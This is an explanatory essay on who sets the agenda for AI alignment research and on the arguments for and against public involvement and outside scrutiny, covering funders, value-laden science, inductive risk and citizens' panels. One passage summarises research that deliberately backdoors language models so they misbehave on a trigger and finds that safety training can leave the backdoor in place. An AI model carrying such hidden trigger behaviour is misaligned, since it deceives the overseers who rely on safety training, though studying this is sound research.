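# Public involvement and outside scrutiny in AI alignment research

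## What alignment research is and who directs it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems robustly pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to tell whether they do. Most current work concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software agents that companies build on them. The findings affect people outside the field because a company is more likely to release a model it judges to be aligned. So far, researchers and the companies and foundations that pay them have mostly decided among themselves which problems to study, what counts as solving them, and how much evidence is enough. Public involvement and outside scrutiny would give other people a part in those decisions or a way to check them.

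The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds research on them, describes alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Alignment differs from capability, which is how skilled a system is. A program that keeps losing a video game may play badly, or it may be very good at something other than winning, such as piling up points in a corner of the map. Only the second case is misalignment, and greater skill would make the problem worse.

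### Technical and ethical alignment

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes two tasks that are both called alignment. Technical alignment means building a system that robustly tries to do what its designers want, whatever that is. Ethical alignment means choosing the right goals for the system. A shopping assistant that reliably steers customers towards the most expensive product, because the shop wants it to, is technically aligned. Whether the shop should want that is a question of ethical alignment. By convention, "alignment" without an adjective means the technical task.

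Dung argues that current alignment practice mixes technical work with ethics, because a researcher who reports that some training made a model harmless has already relied on a view of what harm is. On this account, engineers are not doing purely technical work and leaving the ethics to everyone else.

### Two kinds of study

The most common way to align a language model is to train it on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Dung describes it, people first rank several of the model's answers, typically by how helpful, harmless and honest they seem. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, which predicts how well raters would like any new answer. They then gradually adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores from the second one. In a much-cited 2022 study, Yuntao Bai, Andy Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic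 left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to the raters, who were online workers paid by the task. They reported that the training made large models more capable as well as better behaved. The judgement that the models behaved better rests on what those raters preferred, and a rater in a hurry may mark down a long, careful answer that would have helped more than a short one.

Other researchers make a faulty model on purpose, to see whether safety training repairs it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave if and only if the user's message contained a particular trigger. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call the model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists breed to study a disease. The team then applied the standard remedies, which were training on ratings, further training on examples of good answers,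 and adversarial training, in which researchers search for messages that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Dung reports that in some cases all of these together failed to remove the backdoor. This is evidence that safety training can leave a fault of this kind in place, but not evidence about how often such faults arise when nobody plants them. The method also requires someone to build a small version of the thing people fear, which raises the question, mostly absent from the rating studies, of who should agree to the experiment beforehand.

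### Who sets the agenda

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, funder or laboratory chooses to work on, and their order of priority. Companies, philanthropic funders, governments and universities each set part of the agenda for alignment, with very unequal resources.

AI companies own the most capable models and most of the computing power for studying them. How much they devote to alignment is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers disclose how they divide their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. This figure covers one week at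 one company, relies on the company's own classification, and includes safety work other than alignment.

One company's management can redirect, in a single announcement, about as many people as one of the best-resourced public bodies in the field has on its technical staff. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 employees would join the dozens who had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute gives its entire technical staff as "100+". Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

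Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Only part of this money goes to alignment research. The foundation's technical safety team alone granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a fellowship programme that trains safety researchers.

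The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers published on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $100 million from the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic. Many of its numbers are guesses and it counts some money twice, but by its figures Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total.

A few people can make these decisions quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs the active approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit that does mathematical and experimental alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from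 Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million as outright funding and $52 million as dependent on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. To influence the decision, an outside panel would have had to assemble, learn the subject and reach a view within those six weeks.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer source of money. OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over a year in four areas, from curing diseases to community programmes. Only one of the four, "AI resilience", includes AI safety, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s guess for safety in 2026 is $250 million. The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* explains that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment,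 and that the Foundation now considers this "only one part of the puzzle". Both views are defensible, but researchers who hope for the Foundation's money have to work with the Foundation's view.

Governments pay for a smaller but growing share. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million per financial year for all its work, including alignment. It also leads the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million guided by a board of expert advisers. Part of the fund's money comes from companies whose products the research concerns, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the gift as support for ideas pursued outside the leading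 companies. Having many backers gives the fund some protection against the influence of any one of them, but it still relies partly on company money.

Canada and Germany are giving 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that is designing an AI system to monitor other AI systems, BetaKit reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero says its non-profit form insulates it from market and government pressures, though the two governments are now paying for its expansion.

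Universities produce a good deal of alignment research but often depend on others for equipment. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that the chipmaker promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years, with projects at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College among the beneficiaries. Independent non-profit laboratories often depend on others for money. FAR.AI, one of the larger ones, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving first among the principal supporters.

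People also move between these organisations. Resolution's founders came from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research non-profit. They include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. The head of Redwood Research advises the Alignment Project, and Coefficient Giving staff recently recommended a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. None of this is improper, and a young field has few experienced people. But a researcher who changes employer, or a project that looks for a second opinion, may well meet the same people and the same funder again.

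Publication records offer some evidence that alignment researchers collaborate little outside their field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, comparing AI safety, which includes alignment, with AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions. It found that 83% of co-author links were within the same field, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. The divide is clearer in who works with whom than in what people write about, because the study classified papers using keywords and a language model, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers used both fields' vocabulary across their work. AI ethics is the field closest to alignment, so links to sociology or public health are probably fewer still.

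*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that, across AI research as a whole, industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and less often cite work without industry funding. The study does not examine alignment research separately, and company funding may matter more or less there than in other areas of AI.

### How results appear

Alignment results reach readers by several main routes. Companies publish reports on their own websites and choose what goes in them. These include "system cards", which describe the tests a model went through before release. Researchers also post preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review, such as Dung's manuscript on values. Many results and research plans appear as posts on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where Resolution announced its grant. Readers there often respond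 within hours, and some of the criticism is expert and severe, but nobody has to answer it.

Conferences are the main route to publication that requires peer review. In machine learning they fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences, and referees whom the authors did not choose decide which papers are accepted. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety at the twelve conferences they studied, out of about 102,000 papers. Their count leaves out preprints, which make up much of what the field reads. Most referees are themselves machine-learning researchers, who can catch a faulty experiment but are less likely to ask whether it was worth doing or whether its definition of harm would satisfy anyone outside the profession.

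### Outsiders, and what they might do

An outside reviewer is anyone who assesses the research without belonging to the field or to the organisation that produces it. An alignment researcher at a non-profit who checks a company's results is therefore not an outside reviewer. Such a researcher has no stake in the company's sales, but shares the field's training and assumptions, and perhaps the field's main funder.

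Outside reviewers of alignment research can include specialists from other fields, people affected by the technology, and members of the public chosen by lot. Among the specialists, a statistician can judge whether a sample supports a conclusion, and an ethicist can spot a contested value in a definition. Affected people bring practical knowledge. A nurse whose hospital adopts an AI system, for example, knows which of its errors would hurt patients and which would only annoy the staff. She also has a direct stake in the answer, which gives her a claim to be heard but also gives others a reason to weigh her views with care. Members of the public chosen by lot need no expertise or special stake. They have a claim to be heard because, as a group, they resemble the population that will live with the results. A citizens' panel brings such people together, briefs them, and asks them to deliberate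 and give a verdict. Dung proposes using these panels to examine the value assumptions in alignment research, alongside criticism from ethicists and studies with ordinary users. Most affected people and nearly all panel members would be lay reviewers, meaning outside reviewers with no professional training in the science under review.

Involvement means taking part in decisions, such as which projects get money or how a study will define harm. Scrutiny means checking what researchers did and whether their claims follow from it. In a study that trains a model on ratings, outsiders could be involved by helping to choose the raters and their instructions. They could scrutinise it afterwards by asking a different group to rate the answers and seeing whether the model still looks harmless. In a study of a deliberately faulty model, outsiders might vote on whether to build it, and could later test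 the claim that safety training failed. Involvement and scrutiny can occur separately, since a panel may help to choose a project but never see the results, and an auditor may read every file but be unable to change the next experiment.

Public input on how a model should behave differs from public input on research. A company might ask thousands of people whether its chatbot should discuss suicide methods with a novelist, and write the majority's answer into the model's rules. Those people would have influenced the product but had no say in how the company tests whether the model follows the rule, how many failures it tolerates, or whether it studies that problem at all. The raters in the 2022 study were in much the same position. Their judgements shaped the model, but other people designed the study and interpreted the results.

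## Should outsiders have a say? The arguments and the objections

In a paper on values in alignment research, Dung argues at length for opening the field to outsiders. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists the paper as forthcoming in the journal *Inquiry*, so the journal has evidently accepted it, although the circulating manuscript still carries a notice that it has not been peer reviewed. No reply seems to have been published yet, so the objections come mostly from an older dispute over whether moral and political values belong in science at all.

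### Dung's argument step by step

Both sides in that dispute accept that values help to decide whether a university studies malaria or baldness, whether experimenters may use live animals, and what a government does with the findings. They disagree about which values should influence the research itself, including how scientists design a study, classify its data, and judge when the evidence is good enough. Defenders of the "value-free ideal" hold that only epistemic values, meaning those that indicate truth, such as accuracy, should influence this work. They would exclude non-epistemic values, which include ethical, political and commercial ones.

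Dung assumes, as most specialists now do, that the value-free ideal is wrong for many sciences. He adds that some sciences are more value-laden than others. A toxicologist who declares a pesticide safe makes a decision that will affect farmers and children within a few years, while a physicist who chooses between two models of a distant star does not. Dung calls a science strongly value-laden if it has a high chance of error, its errors quickly do serious harm, and its central claims have value judgements built into them.

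He argues that alignment research fits this description. The field is young and has no settled methods or concepts, so mistakes are likely. Its results influence which models companies release, and may influence which ones governments regulate. People who worry about racist chatbots and people who worry about human extinction agree that the stakes are high. The field's central words, such as "aligned", "safe" and "harmless", all express approval.

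Dung does not make this claim about every project. A mistake in studying the inner workings of a very small model may do little harm. He also thinks machine learning in general is less value-laden than alignment research, since a team can build a more accurate image classifier without any view of what harm is.

He then argues that the field handles its values badly. Researchers seldom state them and have no systematic way to choose them, though they have many ways to test empirical claims. If raters' verdicts are a poor guide to harmlessness, a study that reports a gain in harmlessness is wrong even when every measurement in it is accurate. People may then trust a system that later fails, or use a chatbot whose makers have passed off their own opinions about acceptable speech as a scientific result.

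He proposes that researchers state their value assumptions, that people inside and outside the field criticise those assumptions, and that organisations without strong commercial interests do more of the work. The reasons for these proposals differ, and some of them do not involve the general public.

### How much evidence is enough

One argument for giving outsiders a say concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, where the two errors do different harm. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), illustrated it with studies that test whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed groups counts as an effect. For a given experiment, requiring a larger difference clears more harmful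 chemicals but condemns fewer harmless ones. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error. To choose the standard deliberately, a researcher has to weigh needless regulation against avoidable cancers.

Douglas describes this weighing in words, but a little decision theory makes it exact. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model. Let p be the probability, given all the tests so far, that the model is misaligned. Let H be the harm of releasing it if it is misaligned, and let D be the cost of withholding it if it is not, which includes the company's lost revenue and the help that users would have had. The expected harm of release is p × H. The expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) × D. Release is justified only if the first figure is smaller, which works out as:

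p < D / (D + H)

Two people can read the same test results, agree that a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and still disagree about whether to release it. If one of them thinks releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, their threshold for withholding it is 1%. They will release the model, because the expected harm from release is about half the expected harm from waiting. If the other thinks it would do 999 times as much harm, their threshold is 0.1%. They will withhold the model, because the expected harm from release is about five times the expected harm from waiting.

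These two people may agree about everything the tests measured. Further tests could end their disagreement in practice by moving p below 0.1% or above 1%, but could not show whose ratio was right. The ratio depends partly on facts, such as how many people a misaligned model would injure. It also depends on how each person weighs those injuries against, for example, a year's delay to a useful medical tool, which no experiment can settle.

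The calculation is crude. It treats alignment as a yes-or-no matter, an assumption that Simon Friederich and Dung question in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*. It also puts every harm on one scale and leaves out the option of a limited release. A person who especially dreads irreversible harm might want a stricter rule than expected cost. But a more refined calculation would need more value judgements.

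The company bears much of D, but strangers bear most of H. Suppose H is 99D, but the company bears only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost reputation. If the company counted only its own losses, it would act as if H were 9.9D, and its threshold would be about 9% instead of 1%. It would then release a model with a 5% chance of being misaligned, even if it were honest and its science were correct. This is a strong reason to let others help set the threshold, especially the people who would bear the harm.

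Douglas argues that inductive risk concerns the researchers who estimate p, as well as the managers and regulators who decide on releases, because it enters when researchers choose a method, classify the data and interpret them. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of every thousand, a test of 500 independent conversations has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, while a test of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. A researcher who runs the smaller test to save money has accepted a larger risk of missing the fault, and someone who later reads "we observed no failures" may not realize this.

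One objection to letting values into this work comes from Sikorski (2024), who argues in *Values, Bias and Replicability* that anyone who abandons the value-free ideal must also accept some notorious practices as legitimate, including bias in favour of a study's funder. Douglas's answer is to limit the role of values. In a later book, which *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* discusses and challenges, she holds that values should not act as reasons in their own right when scientists interpret evidence or accept a theory. On this view, a researcher may demand more evidence that a model is safe because a mistake would be terrible, but she should not conclude that it is safe because she or her employer would like it to be.

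This rules out the crudest kind of funder bias, but I don't think it fully answers Sikorski. A company that sincerely fears delay could still demand overwhelming evidence of danger before accepting that a model is unsafe. Douglas's rule would allow this because it is an indirect use of values. A critic who objects to it has to say whose values should set the standard of evidence.

### Claims with a value judgement inside them

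Values also enter through what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims, which Dung reports she defines as empirical claims in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. In the science of wellbeing, which Alexandrova studies, "long commutes reduce wellbeing" is partly a claim about commuters and partly about what a good life contains. "This training makes the model harmless" is also a mixed claim, because the definition of "harmless" depends on a value judgement.

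Inductive risk shrinks as evidence accumulates, but further testing does not remove the value judgement from a mixed claim. If a model refuses all questions about drug doses, one person may call it harmless, while another may call the refusal a harm because it leaves the parent of a feverish child without help. The judgement also affects general findings. Researchers may conclude that a certain kind of model is easy to align, when it is easy to align only with their own idea of helpfulness.

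The 2022 Anthropic study left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to paid raters, although, according to Dung, the researchers wrote that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to determine how a model ought to behave. They considered the raters' judgements sufficient for exploring technical alignment, and they did not present their main results as dependent on the choice to use raters.

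Dung based his complaint about unstated values on a handful of well-known studies and said that only a comprehensive review could show how common the practice is. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) have since done part of that review in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They collected 576 papers that cite four influential papers on training models from human preferences, and kept 94 that dealt seriously with aligning AI to human values. Two team members read each paper against a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers contained no definition or description of values, and that 91% did not identify whose values were meant. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who had rated the model's answers, and that number was usually below 100.

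The percentages are rough. Two readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. The team set out to criticise the field, and its choice of starting papers favours work on human ratings over, for example, studies of deliberately faulty models. Dung also wants papers to present their results as dependent on their values, and a paper can define its values without doing that. Still, the findings suggest the same conclusion as his examples.

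Some researchers are clearer about whose preferences their models are aligned to. Smart and colleagues quote a sentence from a 2022 OpenAI paper, which says that its method aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own raters and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

### Reasons that reach the general public

Researchers can state a value openly and still have chosen a bad one, and philosophers disagree about what makes a value good. Dung uses Andrew Schroeder's distinction between ethical and political approaches. On an ethical approach, researchers should adopt the morally correct values, and might consult moral philosophers to find them. On a political approach, they should adopt values that have some basis in what the public thinks, because the public will live with the results. Even an excellent philosophical argument that H is 999D would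 not, on the political approach, entitle a laboratory to impose that figure on a population that puts it at 99D.

Dung suggests combining the two approaches. Only the political one requires finding out what the public thinks, and even it does not have to involve ordinary people directly. In *Democratic Values* (2021), Schroeder argued that scientists who must rely on values should use those of the public or its representatives, so consulting a legislature or a regulator might be enough. The case for asking citizens directly is stronger where elected bodies have not considered the question, which is likely for something as specific as how many of a chatbot's answers in a thousand may be harmful.

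Collecting many opinions may not be enough either. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training a model to follow a written list of principles. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, from their research group MINT, they concluded that none of the three can justify a model's answers, or make them politically legitimate, on matters where reasonable people disagree. They were writing about the behaviour of models, but if they are right, a research team cannot make its definition of harm legitimate simply by hiring more raters.

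Philip Kitcher's idea of well-ordered science applies the democratic argument to the research agenda. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher proposed that science is well ordered when it pursues the questions that people with different outlooks would choose after an ideal discussion, in which they learned what the sciences could offer and understood one another's needs. He distinguished this from a vote on people's existing preferences, which he expected to produce short-sighted choices. In alignment research, the discussion might concern a choice that a few funders and companies now make: how to divide money between research on systems that could one day escape human control and research on chatbots that flatter lonely users today.

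Nobody can hold Kitcher's ideal discussion, and a thoughtful expert who tried to guess how it would end would probably make a guess that resembled their own preferences. Consulting real people is a way to check that guess.

Some people also know things that specialists do not. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after radioactive rain from the Chernobyl accident fell on their hills. Government scientists at first expected the contamination to fade within weeks. They had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills it stayed available to plants for years. The farmers did not know the chemistry, but they knew how their sheep grazed and how the ground varied, and they could see that some of the scientists' experiments would not work on hill farms.

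An alignment team testing whether a model will help someone threaten a neighbour might learn from an interpreter who knows which polite phrases are threats in a particular community. This is a reason to involve people with relevant experience, but not to choose them at random. The argument is weaker for studies of a model's internal calculations, because few people have everyday experience that is relevant to them.

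### Reasons that call for more varied experts

Other arguments for outside scrutiny can hold even if none of the reviewers are laypeople. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that objectivity depends on how a scientific community organises criticism as well as on how carefully each scientist thinks. People who share an assumption rarely notice it, so a community needs critics who do not share it, places where they can publish their criticism, and members who change their minds when the criticism is good.

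Feminist critiques of science gave this view much of its force. In *Values in Science*, Douglas credits them with leading philosophers to look more deeply at science's social structures. A favourite example is the study of apes and monkeys, in which researchers long interpreted primate societies from a male-centred point of view. In *For Values in Science*, a review of recent defences of the value-free ideal, Brown notes that many feminist philosophers reject the common account that researchers then removed this bias and became neutral. These philosophers argue that more egalitarian values replaced the old ones and helped people to see what others had missed.

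The critics in that case were mostly trained scientists and scholars. Longino's argument therefore supports bringing sociologists, safety engineers and researchers from other countries into alignment research, where the publication records suggest that people write mainly with one another. Lay people might contribute too, but only where they understand an assumption well enough to challenge it. Her demand that scientists respond to criticism may be harder to meet, since nobody has to answer a critical comment on a discussion site.

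*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) draws on Douglas to argue that research can involve values and still be objective, and that developers would improve training on human ratings by recruiting a more diverse group of raters. These raters would be ordinary people, but like those in the 2022 study, they would have no say in the research design.

Another reason to look beyond the companies is that commercial interests can distort their research. Dung warns of "alignment washing", in which a company does alignment research to improve its image and avoids any approach that would reduce its profits. He compares this to the tobacco industry's funding of researchers who doubted that smoking causes cancer. The comparison shows what can happen when an industry pays for research on its own products, but it is not evidence that AI companies have done the same. Their incentives also differ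 in one respect, because customers will not keep paying for a system that ignores their instructions.

Dung does not want the companies to stop, because he thinks they would probably spend the money on making models more capable instead. He would prefer more public funding, mainly for universities. He argues that this would help even if universities were no less biased, because people in different institutions and countries would bring different assumptions. Philanthropic and government funding for the field has grown since he wrote, so his picture of a field run almost entirely by a few profit-seeking companies is somewhat out of date.

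Making funding more independent requires researchers with different employers, and adding lay reviewers does not help with that. Outside experts can also have interests of their own. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a blog post, discusses a letter that urges philosophy journals to make authors disclose their commercial ties. An ethicist who advises an AI company may give excellent criticism of alignment research, but readers should know who pays her.

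### Could researchers leave the values to other people?

Defenders of the value-free ideal would reply that much of this is unnecessary. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions if they word their findings carefully and make their uncertainties explicit. He holds up as an example the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports to governments on climate research. An alignment researcher who followed this advice would report that p is about 0.5% and let a regulator supply the ratio of H to D, instead of calling the model safe herself.

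Dung reports that Uwe Peters makes a similar case about mixed claims. Researchers can turn the value judgement into a condition: if harmlessness means whatever these raters approve of, then this training increases harmlessness. The clause after "then" is an ordinary empirical claim. Someone else can decide whether to accept the condition, and values influence only the choice of topic. If this works, outsiders have an important role in using alignment research but little reason to interfere with how researchers do it.

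Dung mainly answers that alignment researchers do not write this way. To meet the standard, they would have to identify their ethical assumptions as ethical, present their results as dependent on those assumptions, and mention reasonable alternatives. This is a fair criticism of present practice, but it does not show that the advice is wrong. Dung even adopts some of it, recommending conditional statements where an assumption is both important and hard to settle.

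Brown argues that the method could never be enough on its own. The figure of 0.5% is an estimate, and another way of modelling the same tests might have produced 0.2% or 2%. A researcher who reports a single number has decided that the risk of being wrong is acceptable. She could add an estimate of how likely the number is to be right, but she would then have to make the same judgment about that estimate. She also makes many smaller choices earlier, such as which conversations to include and how to count a borderline answer, and she cannot refer all of them to a regulator.

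Caution can also make advice less useful. A report with two hundred conditions might be faultless but no use to a minister who has to decide by Friday. Brown draws on Kevin Elliott's principle that scientists should not "pass the buck" when their judgement could help people decide. How much usefulness to give up for caution depends on what is at stake, which is again a matter of values. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that even the climate panel does not escape the problem.

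Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends an older version of the view that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga, whose work Brown discusses, concede that science cannot be free of values but think researchers should usually act as if it should be. They want researchers to find the points where people with different values would draw different conclusions, and to remove as many as they can. In the example of the two readers, a larger test that brought p down to 0.05% would satisfy both of them. Brown objects that deciding when such a test is worth the extra resources requires a value judgement. That is true, but the test would still remove one source of disagreement between the two readers.

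Another compromise is to settle the values at the start. *Project(ion) Management* examines a proposal by Wendy Parker under which researchers translate people's practical concerns into purely epistemic goals, and then work towards those goals without returning to the values. A public body could, for example, define harm and set a tolerable failure rate, then leave the laboratory alone. The paper finds that this gains little, because research is open-ended and nobody can foresee all the choices involved. This seems a serious difficulty in alignment, where a model may behave in ways that no one thought to define.

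The division of labour also depends on society deciding the moral question. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) repeats a warning from the philosopher Margit Sutrop that developers may assume this question will be solved once AI is technically capable enough, while society remains undecided about its priorities. A finding that depends on which values society chooses is of little help if a company quietly chooses them itself.

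### The case for scientific self-government

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a well-known defence of leaving scientists alone. He compared research to a group assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. The group works best when each person watches the others and looks for the next piece that can now be placed. A manager directing everyone from the centre would slow the group to the pace of one mind. Nobody understands the whole of science, but each scientist can judge work close to their own, and these overlapping judgements maintain standards across the whole. On this view, outsiders who steer research towards public goals will mostly slow it down, because they cannot see which pieces are ready to be placed.

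This is a good argument against letting a panel choose a laboratory's methods, but a less persuasive defence of how alignment research works now. Polanyi was mainly defending basic science, whose benefits nobody can predict, whereas alignment research has a declared practical purpose. The field is also not much like his republic, because a few company executives and one large foundation already steer much of it from the centre. Someone who accepts Polanyi's reasoning should also object to that. His argument hardly applies to outsiders who check a safety claim after the work is done, because they do not direct anyone's research.

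A related objection is about freedom. Many people entered alignment research out of moral conviction, often a fear that AI could cause human extinction, which most of their fellow citizens may not have shared. Dung thinks a liberal society should let people try to improve the world even if the public disagrees with them, so alignment research based on unusual values is legitimate within some bounds. If a majority could have forbidden work on problems it considered far-fetched, the field might have started later.

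Freedom of inquiry is a much stronger defense of a researcher's choice of question than of a decision to expose strangers to risk. A researcher who studies an unpopular question with her own time or a willing donor's money imposes almost nothing on anyone else. But she can endanger others if she builds a dangerous model to study it, or if her verdict helps put a product in front of millions of people.

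### When the public is mistaken

The most familiar objection to lay involvement is that lay people do not understand the research. They cannot tell whether a training run went wrong, and an alignment researcher might reasonably resent taking orders from them. The usual reply is that lay people can be consulted on other questions, such as how to compare a wrongful refusal with a dangerous answer, where a technical education gives no special authority.

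The reply only partly succeeds, because the technical and moral questions are hard to separate. People can't judge how much a failure matters without knowing what it is and how often it happens. Dung accepts that alignment researchers may have some special expertise in judging the values in their own field, although they lack other kinds, such as that of ethicists. How well lay people can judge research after being briefed is an empirical question, and their competence probably varies a good deal with the task.

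People can also understand a question and still answer it badly. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science* (2022), Schroeder considered a scientist who invites the public to help with a value-laden choice and finds that it holds values she considers morally unacceptable. He argued that she may set the public's judgement aside and remain committed to democratic science, but only in a limited set of cases. A researcher could reasonably refuse a definition of harm that ignored harm to an ethnic minority, but not one that merely drew the line somewhere she wouldn't have.

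*Managing Values in Science* (2026) argues that if scientists always follow the values a democracy currently endorses, they become less able to help the public revise those values. A psychiatrist in the 1950s who deferred to majority opinion would have kept classifying homosexuality as an illness. Deferring to experts would have been no better, because most psychiatrists at the time agreed with the majority. The paper proposes that scientists instead work systematically with a range of values. In alignment research, that might mean reporting how a model scores on several definitions of harm, so that readers can see where the results differ.

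Some defenders of the value-free ideal fear that the public will stop trusting scientists who admit to using values. de Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, lists lost trust among four common worries, along with distorted findings, the imposition of scientists' values on others, and the use of objectionable values. Brown replies that survey evidence gives reason to doubt that trust would fall. Even if it did, hiding the values would be a poor remedy for a field whose claims people rely on, since they might well find out.

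Dung treats public opinion, including the verdict of a citizens' panel, as one factor among several. He wants alignment research to be "informed and modestly constrained, but not handcuffed" by it, and he says the same of expert opinion. The phrase leaves open who should prevail when researchers reject a panel's objection. The calculation with H and D suggests that the answer should depend on the decision. The public has a strong claim to constrain a choice that exposes other people to serious harm, but a much weaker claim to constrain a researcher's choice of which hypothesis to test first.

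## Choosing which decisions to open, to whom, and with how much power

If the strength of the public's claim depends on the decision, anyone who wants to open a research programme first has to separate its decisions. Six matter most in alignment research: which questions to fund, how to define terms such as "harmless", how much evidence to require, whether to allow a risky experiment, what to publish, and which safety claim to base a release on. Each involves both value questions and technical questions, in different proportions. An organisation can open one decision and keep the other five to itself, and it can invite different people to different decisions.

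### Which outsiders know what

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed sorting people by what they can do instead of by their qualifications. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as designing a training run or finding out why it failed. Someone with interactional expertise cannot do the work but can discuss it competently with those who do. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, and he once answered technical questions about their subject as a test. Physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not tell which were his.

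People can also become experts through experience, without formal training. Collins and Evans put Wynne's Cumbrian sheep farmers in this group, but disliked the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that any member of the public would have done as well. A shopkeeper from the nearest town probably knew no more about hill sheep than the government scientists did.

For alignment research, interactional expertise may be the hardest kind to find. It takes years to acquire, usually by spending time with the researchers, so the people who have it may also have picked up the field's assumptions.

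Collins and Evans meant their scheme for technical questions. They did not think that knowing how to train a model gave anyone extra authority over what counts as harm.

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that ordinary peer review is not enough when facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. An "extended peer community" of specialists from other disciplines and anyone with a stake in the issue should then judge the quality of the work. Its members can challenge how scientists have defined the problem. They can also bring evidence of their own, as families in Woburn, Massachusetts, did when they mapped cases of childhood leukaemia in their town.

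Alignment research fits all four conditions fairly well. But almost everybody has a stake in a technology that hundreds of millions of people use, so an extended peer community for alignment would have no obvious boundary. Having a stake also doesn't make someone right about a technical matter. A workable compromise is to follow Collins and Evans on the technical part of a decision, and Funtowicz and Ravetz on the part that concerns values.

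Even then, a small random sample can miss the people with most at stake. A British survey of 3,513 adults, described in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, found that Black and Asian people were much more concerned than others about tools such as facial recognition in policing. If a group makes up 4% of the population, a panel of 12 people drawn at random has a 61% chance of including none of its members. An organisation that wants to hear from such a group has to recruit its members deliberately.

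### One study, six decisions

The 2022 Anthropic study, which trained an assistant on human ratings, is no longer current, but it is a good practice case because its methods are simple and its team faced nearly all six decisions.

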